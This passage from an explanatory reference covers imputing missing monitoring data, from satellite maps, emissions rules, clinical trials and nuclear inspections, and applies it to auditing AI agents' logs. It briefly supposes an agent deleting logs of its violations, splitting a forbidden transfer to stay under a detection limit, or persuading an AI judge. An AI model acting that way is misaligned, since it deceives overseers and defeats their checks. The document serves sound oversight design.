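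Some gaps have innocent causes, such as poor reception in crowded waters, so a missing signal does not prove that a crew was fishing illegally. Radar satellites provide better evidence because they detect metal hulls day or night, through cloud, and without the crew's cooperation. A radar image may not identify the ship, but it can show that a vessel was inside the protected area when no transponder there was broadcasting, which interpolation cannot show however good the model is.

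Researchers have measured the effect of such evasion on land. In 2008 Brazil blacklisted municipalities with heavy deforestation and enforced the law more strictly there. The government's satellite monitor, Prodes, could not detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, reanalyse a study of this policy. Using Prodes data, they estimate that the blacklist reduced the annual deforestation rate by 0.50 percentage points. Using MapBiomas, a finer satellite map, they estimate a reduction more than a fifth smaller. They attribute the difference to landholders who responded to the blacklist by clearing smaller patches, which Prodes missed.

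Prodes recorded these patches as forest, so nothing in its data marked a gap, just as an unlogged email leaves no visible gap in a log. Proctor and colleagues then treated the finer map as if it covered only a random 30% of the area and used multiple imputation to estimate its values elsewhere. This removed 83% of the bias. The imputation worked because the finer map had recorded the small clearings in both blacklisted and other areas. A model with access only to Prodes would have had no examples of them.

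### Why filled maps understate differences

In the examples so far, filled values were a minority or at least appeared alongside real measurements, but many maps consist entirely of filled values. No one has surveyed the wealth of every village in Africa, but a model trained on the villages with survey data can predict it from satellite images. Economists then use the map to study whether an aid programme made villages richer.

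Such predictions tend to be less extreme than the true values, so the map shows poor villages as richer than they are and rich villages as poorer. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe a village with a wealth score of 80 whose image resembles those of thousands of villages with scores near 70. A model trained to minimise its average error will predict a score closer to 70.

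Models trained on surveys from about 69,000 places in 30 African countries predicted a rise of only 0.79 points, on average, for each extra point of true wealth. If an aid programme raised wealth by 5 points, a map of these predictions would therefore show a rise of about 4.

The correction they call linear calibration reverses the shrinkage. If the prediction is $\hat Y = kY + m$ plus noise, the analyst estimates $k$ and $m$ on places with survey data and uses

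$$\hat Y_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\hat Y-m}{k}$$

In a simulation, uncorrected predictions recovered 54% of the true effect on average, and linear calibration recovered 101%. A more flexible correction did about as well. Both corrections need survey data only when the map is made, so many later studies can use the same map. But they assume that the shrinkage and the errors are the same with and without the programme. Pettersson and colleagues warn users not to treat the corrected values as fully unbiased.

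That assumption often fails. Proctor and colleagues write a mapped outcome as $\tilde y=\theta+\lambda y+u$, where $y$ is the true value and $u$ is the remaining error. If the true effect of $x$ on $y$ is $\beta$, an analyst who uses the map will on average find

$$\lambda\beta+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,u)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

The first term is the shrinkage. The second appears when the map's errors depend on $x$, as they did when the blacklist changed the size of clearings. In one of their examples, air monitors showed that a US pollution programme reduced fine particles by 1.03 micrograms per cubic metre. For the satellite data, $\lambda$ was 0.432 and the second term was −0.132. The formula gives 0.432 × (−1.03) − 0.132 = −0.58, and the satellite data did show roughly half the true effect.

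Across 40 pairs of variables, such as income and forest cover, they found that the second term caused most of the bias. When they treated mapped values as measurements, fewer than a quarter of the nominal 95% intervals contained the answer from the real data.

### Correcting a map with measurements on the ground

If researchers can measure a random sample of places, they can use the same correction as for a model judge. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) estimated how US forest cover changes with elevation, using 67,968 points from a map and 500 with real measurements. The interval from the map alone missed the right answer. The corrected interval contained it and was much narrower than one from the 500 measurements alone. In the paper's best case, adding a map improved precision as much as having 17 times as many measurements.

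They recommend that anyone who publishes a map also publish a random set of measurements withheld from the model. A vendor that fills gaps in an auditor's records could do the same with human-checked sessions.

Proctor and colleagues prefer multiple imputation, using a model that predicts the true value from the map and the other variables in the analysis. With 12,000 measured places chosen at random, multiple imputation reduced the median bias to 2%, from 23% when the map supplied the explanatory variable and 10% when it supplied the outcome. More than 90% of the intervals contained the right answer.

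Researchers often measure whatever places they can reach. To imitate this, Proctor and colleagues divided the United States into a checkerboard and used measurements from squares of one colour to fill in places in the other. As the squares grew to about 1,600 km across, average coverage fell from 92% to about 19% when the map supplied the explanatory variable. When the map supplied the outcome, imputation did better than the uncorrected map only when the squares were about 200 km across or smaller. With fewer than about 500 measurements, the imputed outcomes had a larger median bias than the uncorrected ones.

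Lu and colleagues object that multiple imputation doesn't guarantee coverage and depends on assumptions about the map's errors. Proctor and colleagues found that multiple imputation did at least as well as the alternatives, including the correction that Lu and colleagues use. Having a random sample is probably more important than which of the two methods is used with it.

### Which relationship carries over

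Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*. It applies to studies whose measurements come from outside the trial, even when the imputation model is correct.

Suppose researchers pay some farmers not to burn their fields after harvest and use satellite images to see whether the payments work. They have no ground measurements from the trial, but inspectors visited fields in another district and found that half had been burned. In satellite images, 80% of the burned fields there looked burned, and so did 20% of the unburned ones. A field that looks burned therefore has an 80% chance of having been burned, and a field that looks unburned has a 20% chance.

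In the trial, the payments reduce burning from 50% of fields to 30%, and the share of fields that look burned falls from 50% to 38%. If the researchers fill in each field with the probability from the other district, the estimate for the paid group is 0.38 × 80% + 0.62 × 20% = 42.8%. They would conclude that the payments reduced burning by about 7 points instead of 20.

| Method | No payment | Payment | Estimated effect |
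|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every field | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Fill with probabilities from the other district | 50% | 42.8% | −7.2 points |
| Multiple imputation with the same probabilities | 50% | 42.8% | −7.2 points |
| Multiple imputation with a random sample from both groups in the trial | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Correct for how burned and unburned fields look | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

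The chance that a burned-looking field really burned depends on how common burning is. Burning is rarer among paid farmers, so the chance is 63% for their fields rather than 80%. Multiple imputation draws from the wrong probability many times, which widens the interval but leaves the estimate at 7 points.

Rambachan and colleagues carry over the opposite relationship, which is how a field looks depending on whether it burned. This relationship is more likely to stay the same because the same satellite photographs both districts. Burned fields are 60 percentage points more likely to look burned than unburned ones, and the payments reduced the share that looked burned by 12 points, so burning fell by 12/0.6 = 20 points. When the outcome and the signal are both yes-or-no, this calculation is the sensitivity-specificity correction. Their version also works with the full image.

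They estimate that the common method understated the effect by 47% in a real trial of such payments in India. They also surveyed papers in leading economics journals that used satellite or similar data as outcomes, and about half had filled in the outcome this way. They then tested their own approach on an Indian anti-poverty programme that had real outcomes for all 291 subdistricts. Using outcomes from only 136 of them, they came close to the estimates from the full set.

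Their method can go wrong if payment changes how unburned fields look. For example, if paid farmers plough the stubble into the soil, 30% of their unburned fields might look burned, up from 20%. In total, 45% of their fields would then look burned, and the method would estimate a fall of only 8 points. The researchers can look for such problems by checking whether different features of the image give the same answer, but this check may miss a change that affects all the features.

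The objection does not rule out multiple imputation in general. Proctor and colleagues require that measurements are missing at random and that the imputation model includes every variable in the analysis. Here that means measuring some fields in both groups and using an imputation model that includes whether each farmer was paid. The analysis in the fourth row of the table meets those conditions and gives the right answer. The dispute is about cases where nobody can measure fields in the trial, and there the approach of Rambachan and colleagues relies on the more plausible assumption.

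### Comparing an AI system before and after an update

A company that updates its agent faces the same choice. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 3.0% of transcripts and reviewers found violations in 5.0%. A flagged transcript had an 83% chance of containing a violation, and an unflagged one had a 2.6% chance. Suppose the company uses these same probabilities to fill in verdicts for the new version.

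| True rate after the update | Transcripts flagged | Rate from filled verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 8.0% | 4.5% | 6.2% |

The filled verdicts show only 40% of any change, so a three-point change in either direction looks like about one point. Understating an improvement from 5% to 2% may be harmless, but if the rate worsens from 5% to 8%, the company could dismiss the apparent rise as noise.

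The sensitivity-specificity correction would recover the 2% and the 8% if the judge's error rates were the same for both versions. But a new version that explains its actions more persuasively could mislead the judge, as ploughed fields mislead the satellite. Reviewers would then have to check a random sample from each version.

### Where the comparison with AI logs breaks down

Clouds hide the ground for physical reasons that change little from year to year and don't depend on the satellite. Scientists can therefore measure the difference between cloudy and clear ground at a few stations and apply it widely. The Brazilian landholders, by contrast, changed their behaviour once the monitor's readings began to cost them money, so a correction based on clearings from before 2008 would have failed. An agent that deletes its logs after breaking a rule is more like the landholders than the clouds,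 whether or not it intends to hide anything.

AI systems also change faster than landscapes. A station's measurements may remain useful for decades, while a company may replace its agent several times a year. Methods such as kriging estimate missing values from nearby ones, which suits temperature because two pixels 30 metres apart are usually similar. Two sessions a minute apart may involve different users and tasks, so nearby sessions in a log provide little information about a missing one.

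Earth scientists can't put a weather station under every cloud, but a company controls the network its agent uses and can add a second recorder before any data goes missing. The recorder has to be outside the agent's reach, as a radar satellite is outside the reach of a ship's crew, and it has to record small actions as well as large ones. Otherwise an agent that splits one forbidden transfer into many small ones, for whatever reason, could stay below the detection limit, as the smaller clearings did.

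## Rules for recording, weighing and reporting filled values

Even a company with a second recorder will lose some data, and its staff or software will fill some of the gaps. The company should set rules for filling gaps before any data goes missing, because afterwards someone will usually want a particular answer. The eight rules below are this reference's own proposal, and no company or regulator has tried them as a set.

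### Eight rules

1. Keep the original gap and record its cause. The filled value goes in a new column, and the blank stays where it was. Whether lost sessions resemble surviving ones depends on what destroyed them, so "cause unknown" is a better entry than a guess.
2. Label every value as observed, imputed or missing. For an imputed value, add the imputer's name, its version and everything it received as input, including any prompt. An auditor can then remove the fills, repeat them or notice that the imputer ignored an important variable. Sessions that never had a verdict to lose, such as early crashes, need a separate label.
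3. Store several draws or an interval for each gap. From a single number, nobody can later work out how uncertain the total is.
4. Keep the imputer independent of the system under review. A model from the agent's own family may share the misunderstanding that led to a violation. The agent should not fill gaps in its own record, and neither should staff who will answer for the result.
5. Report the observed-only result, the imputed result and the worst-case bounds together. Readers can then see how far the imputer moved the answer and how far a different assumption could move it.
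6. Fix the decision rule before anyone sees the fills. In the example with the permission system's alerts, two assumptions put the violation rate on opposite sides of the company's 2% limit. A manager who saw both results first could choose the convenient one. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise auditors to agree on the rule with the operator first.
7. Reserve a budget for measuring a random sample of the gaps. If loss depends on what was lost, no test on the surviving records will reveal how wrong the fills are.
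8. Let a filled value open an inquiry, but never let it support by itself a finding that nothing happened. If the alerts suggest a 72% chance of a violation in a lost session, staff have good reason to search for that session's backup first. If a model fills in "no violation", nobody has examined the session, and it stays open.

The last rule still allows filled values in an estimated rate, as long as the report states the assumption behind them. But a rate of 1.0% is not grounds for clearing any particular session. The rule treats the two possible mistakes differently because a needless inquiry takes some staff time, while wrongly clearing a session ends the search.

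### A sample record and a sample report

Under these rules, the record for one of the 2,000 lost sessions might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | No. 4417, 11 minutes long, according to the session counter |
| Item | Reviewer's verdict on rule violations |
| Original entry | Blank (no transcript file) |
| Cause of the gap | Disk failure suspected, not confirmed |
| Status | Imputed |
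| Imputer | Rate model, version 1.2, run by the audit team |
| Inputs | Verdicts on the 8,000 surviving sessions |
| Available but not used | Session length |
| Assumption | Lost sessions contain violations as often as surviving ones |
| Draws | 50, of which 1 is "violation" and 49 are "no violation" |
| Later measurement | None yet |

Someone who kept only the most common draw would record the session as clean. The draws also need numbers, because draw 17 in every session comes from the same round of imputation, which used a single violation rate for all 2,000 sessions. If the company shuffled the draws within each session, it would lose about a fifth of the variance between rounds.

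If the company later recovers the transcript, it records the reviewer's verdict in the last field and keeps the draws. Over time, it can compare the verdicts with the draws to learn how often its imputer is wrong.

The report also needs a decision rule. Suppose the company writes this one before filling in any values. It will keep the agent if the worst-case bounds, or a 95% interval from randomly recovered transcripts, lie entirely within the 2% limit, and withdraw it if they lie entirely above the limit. If neither the bounds nor the interval settles the matter, the company will recover one more batch of transcripts, and withdraw the agent if the answer is still unclear. Until it decides, a person must approve the agent's riskier actions.

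| | First report | After recovering 200 transcripts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a verdict | 8,000 of 10,000 | 8,200 of 10,000 |
| Cause of the gaps | Disk failure suspected | Unknown, but almost certainly not a random disk failure |
| Observed only | 1.0% | 1.0% in surviving sessions, 6.0% in recovered ones |
| Imputed | 1.0% (0.90% to 1.10%) if lost sessions resemble the rest | Withdrawn |
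| Estimate from the random sample | None yet | 2.0% (1.3% to 2.7%) |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.8% to 20.8% | 0.9% to 18.9% |
| The rate reaches 2% if | Lost sessions contain violations 6 times as often as surviving ones | The other 1,800 lost sessions have a 6.0% violation rate |
| Decision | Undecided, so recover 200 transcripts | Undecided, so recover a second and last batch |

A manager who saw only the imputed result in the first report would have decided, with some confidence, to keep the agent. The company checked its backups because of the bounds and the tipping point.

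The limit of two batches also matters, because if the company could keep recovering transcripts until an interval fell below 2%, it would eventually get one by luck. Even with only two checks, at 200 and then 600 transcripts, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true rate is about 9%. Using 97.5% intervals for both checks keeps that chance below 5%, but widens the first interval from 1.3–2.7% to 1.2–2.8%.

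### Emissions monitors

US power plants have had binding rules for filled values since the 1990s. A plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so high readings cost it money. When the monitor in its chimney has no valid reading, the *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the Code of Federal Regulations (Part 75) prescribe a substitute.

The substitute depends on the length of the outage and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours with valid data. The last column below shows the result for a 30-hour outage at an invented plant, with readings of 400 and 420 parts per million (ppm) just before and after:

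| Availability | Short outage | Longer outage | Substitute in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 500 ppm |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 550 ppm |
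| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same | 700 ppm |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 2,000 ppm |

If the true concentration was about 410 ppm, then in the first row the plant pays for a fifth more than it emitted, and in the last row for nearly five times as much as it emitted. A plant with sulphur-removal equipment can report lower values if it can show that the equipment was working during the outage. In the last row, it could report 875 ppm, which is 1.25 times its highest recent reading with the equipment running, unless its maximum expected concentration is higher.

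Much of this agrees with the eight rules. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant to record the monitor's availability for every hour of a gap. The plant's data system calculates the substitute by a known formula, so staff cannot pick a convenient number. Because the formula uses only earlier valid readings, no substitute is calculated from another.

Part 75 departs from the rules by storing a single number for each gap, often one that is deliberately too high. This is reasonable for billing, but a scientist who treated the substitutes as measurements would overestimate emissions. Whether a high or low substitute is the cautious choice also depends on how the value is used. For oxygen, the regulation prescribes low substitutes because a low reading raises the plant's calculated heat input.

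In the session example, availability is exactly 80%, so the scheme gives each lost session the highest recent value. For a yes-or-no verdict that value is "violation", which raises the rate to 20.8%.

The company could soften this by using weekly rates. If the worst recent week had a violation rate of 3%, the lost sessions would add 60 violations and the overall rate would be 1.4%. But when an agent erases the records of its violations, as in the case where the true rate was 2.4%, even the worst week in the surviving records shows too low a rate. Part 75 avoids this problem only in its bottom band, where the substitute does not depend on past readings.

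### Clinical trials

Drug companies used to fill gaps in trial data by carrying each patient's last value forward. If a patient left in month 4, the analyst entered the month 4 result for every later month. This can make a useless drug look effective, even though the method is simple and looks cautious.

Suppose patients with a progressive disease lose one point a month on a memory scale, with or without the drug. After a year, everyone on the placebo has lost 12 points. Half of the patients on the drug leave the trial in month 4 because of side effects, and the analyst records a loss of 4 points for each of them. The average loss in the drug group is then 8 points, so the drug appears to prevent a loss of 4 points, but only because half the patients taking it left before their memory got worse.

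In 2010 the US National Research Council advised against using this method for the main analysis unless there are scientific grounds for its assumption. It also recommended that trial sponsors choose their method for missing data in the protocol, before results arrive, and keep measuring patients who stop taking the drug. These recommendations support choosing the decision rule early and collecting real measurements.

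The international guideline ICH E9(R1), adopted in 2019, calls on sponsors to define exactly which effect a trial should estimate, including how to account for patients who stop the drug or die, before they address missing data. That definition determines which data are missing. An AI company has to make similar choices, such as whether a session that a user abandoned halfway counts towards the violation rate.

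Reusing a refusal score from a model's previous version is a way of carrying values forward, and it risks missing a decline. The practice is tempting in AI oversight because new versions appear so often.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot always be present, so cameras and radiation detectors monitor the material between visits. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) explains that the purpose is "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that the material stayed in peaceful use.

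In September 2021, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to four cameras at an Iranian workshop that made centrifuges. One camera was destroyed, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing, according to Bloomberg (2021). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge" over what the cameras had recorded. The IAEA reported this loss as its finding rather than assuming that the workshop had carried on as before.

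The IAEA treats quantities in the same way. When Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) appeared in November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency's last estimate for Iran's highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency dates that figure to 13 June 2025 and does not give a current one. An overseer can use the same format, giving the last observed value and its date without making a claim about the present.

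Withholding a conclusion does not have to imply wrongdoing. Some countries with little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that limits inspections, and in 2025 the IAEA reported that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for them.

This is the strongest precedent for refusing to treat a filled value as an all-clear, but it also shows the limits of measuring later. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology points out that inspectors who regain access may still be unable to find out what happened during the gap. Similarly, an inventory of an agent's files shows what exists now, but not whether the agent read a confidential file last week.

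A company can't copy the IAEA completely, because the IAEA can leave a question open for years. The company has to decide whether to run its agent tomorrow, so it needs a rule that produces a decision.

### Legal duties

European law will require some companies to keep logs, but no general law specifies how an AI company should fill a gap in them. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, every high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it is in use. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and major changes, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the organisation using the system monitor it.

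Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has stricter minimum requirements. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The start and end times could serve the same purpose as the session counter in the example, if the company stores them separately from the transcripts.

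The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| System | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
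| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A report that relies on filled values may well still be in use after the logs around the gap have been deleted, so the company should store the evidence about the gap's cause with the report.

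Article 12 does not mention missing or imputed entries, but a provision on misleading information may matter more. Under the amended EU law, the EU's AI Office can fine an operator of an AI system it supervises for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also order the operator to retain data. If a company presents a log as a record of events, an unlabelled filled value in it could plausibly count as misleading, though the provision does not address this case.

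### Draft standards for logs

Two technical standards are meant to help companies meet Article 12. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that neither was final. By September, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, according to Zhao and colleagues.

The earlier public draft from ISO/IEC (2025) describes a log entry as containing parts such as a timestamp, a source label, an event code and the data. Entries can come from the system itself, from people or from external systems, and logs can include annotations added later. A company could therefore enter a filled value as an annotation and name the imputer as its source. The draft's general clauses do not require this or define a category for imputed entries, but they do require logs to represent events accurately, and an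 unlabelled fill would be hard to reconcile with that.

Other parts of the draft would help to record why a value is missing. Technical documentation has to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises later clauses on failed operations, retries and fallbacks. Its summary does not mention imputed entries either. No current AI logging standard therefore appears to require a label on filled values, although the final texts could still add this requirement. One extra field for the status of each value would be enough to start with.

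Standards can also create gaps by requiring too little. Zhao and colleagues examined an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on AI agent identity. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. An analyst who needed the recipient would have to reconstruct it from another source.

### Cost

Storing fifty yes-or-no draws for each of 2,000 lost sessions takes only about 12 kilobytes. Most of the effort goes into investigating causes and recovering transcripts. If restoring and reviewing one transcript takes an hour, the first batch of 200 will take 200 hours.

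The company can often avoid this by calculating the worst-case bounds first. If it had lost no more than 120 transcripts, the bounds would lie within the 2% limit, and it would not need to fill or recover any missing values for that decision. The full procedure is worth the effort only when the missing values could change an important decision.

Logging can also slow a system down, as the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges, and more detailed records hold more personal data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an independent second record should keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. This protects privacy but leaves less information for anyone who later has to fill a gap for a different purpose.

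### Penalties for honest outages

A rule that counts every lost session as a violation would punish a company for a broken disk. Part 75 avoids this problem fairly well. A monitor that fails once for three days in a year of continuous operation is still available 99% of the time, so the plant pays for a high but ordinary level of emissions during the gap. Higher substitute values apply only to plants with repeated or long outages.

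An AI company could earn milder treatment of its missing data, as plants with sulphur controls do. If an independent log that the agent cannot write to shows that the permission system blocked all payments during an outage, an auditor has no reason to assume that the agent made forbidden payments in the lost sessions.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting a lost log as a record-keeping finding, separate from the verdict on the agent's conduct. The company can then face a modest consequence for poor logging without a finding that its agent broke rules. Hiding a gap has to bring worse consequences than reporting it, or staff will learn to fill gaps without disclosing it.

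### Gaming cautious fills

If the substitute for a missing value is below the worst possible value, an operator can benefit from losing records it expects to be worse than the substitute. Suppose a regulator assumes a violation rate of 3% for lost sessions, and an operator expects a rate of 10% in one group of 500 sessions, or 50 violations. If those transcripts disappear, the regulator counts only 15. Raising the substitute to 100% removes the incentive to lose transcripts, but it severely penalizes operators for honest outages because every lost session counts as a violation.

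Recovering a random sample of the lost transcripts is a better defence, because the operator cannot choose which ones reviewers will read. It works only if the operator has no access to the backups. If the operator controlled the backups and they are missing too, the worst-case value is easier to justify.

Cautious fills can also make a company look better than it should when they are included in a baseline. Suppose an old version of an agent had a true violation rate of 1.0%, but a cautious fill for its lost sessions raised the recorded rate to 2.0%. If a new version had complete logs and a rate of 1.5%, the violation rate would seem to have fallen by a quarter when it had actually risen by half. For comparisons over time, the analyst should therefore use the observed values and calculate bounds for each version.

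### Decisions that cannot wait

A system that has to allow or block a payment within a second cannot recover transcripts first, and the rules allow it to act on a filled value for the time being. If holding a legitimate payment costs $2 and letting a forbidden one through costs $1,000, holding is cheaper whenever the chance of a violation exceeds about 0.2%. If the usual risk score is missing and the imputer supplies 1.0%, the system should hold the payment.

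The decision should expire, for example after a day, unless a person confirms it or the missing score arrives. The company should also review a random sample of payments that went through on a filled score, to estimate how many forbidden ones it missed.

Blocking an action is sometimes unsafe. If an agent controls a hospital pump, stopping it may harm the patient, so the default might be to keep the last safe setting and call a nurse. An attacker who can make scores disappear could also get payments through a system that allows unscored ones, or halt payments in a system that blocks them. The company therefore has to choose the default separately for each kind of action and watch for sudden increases in missing scores.
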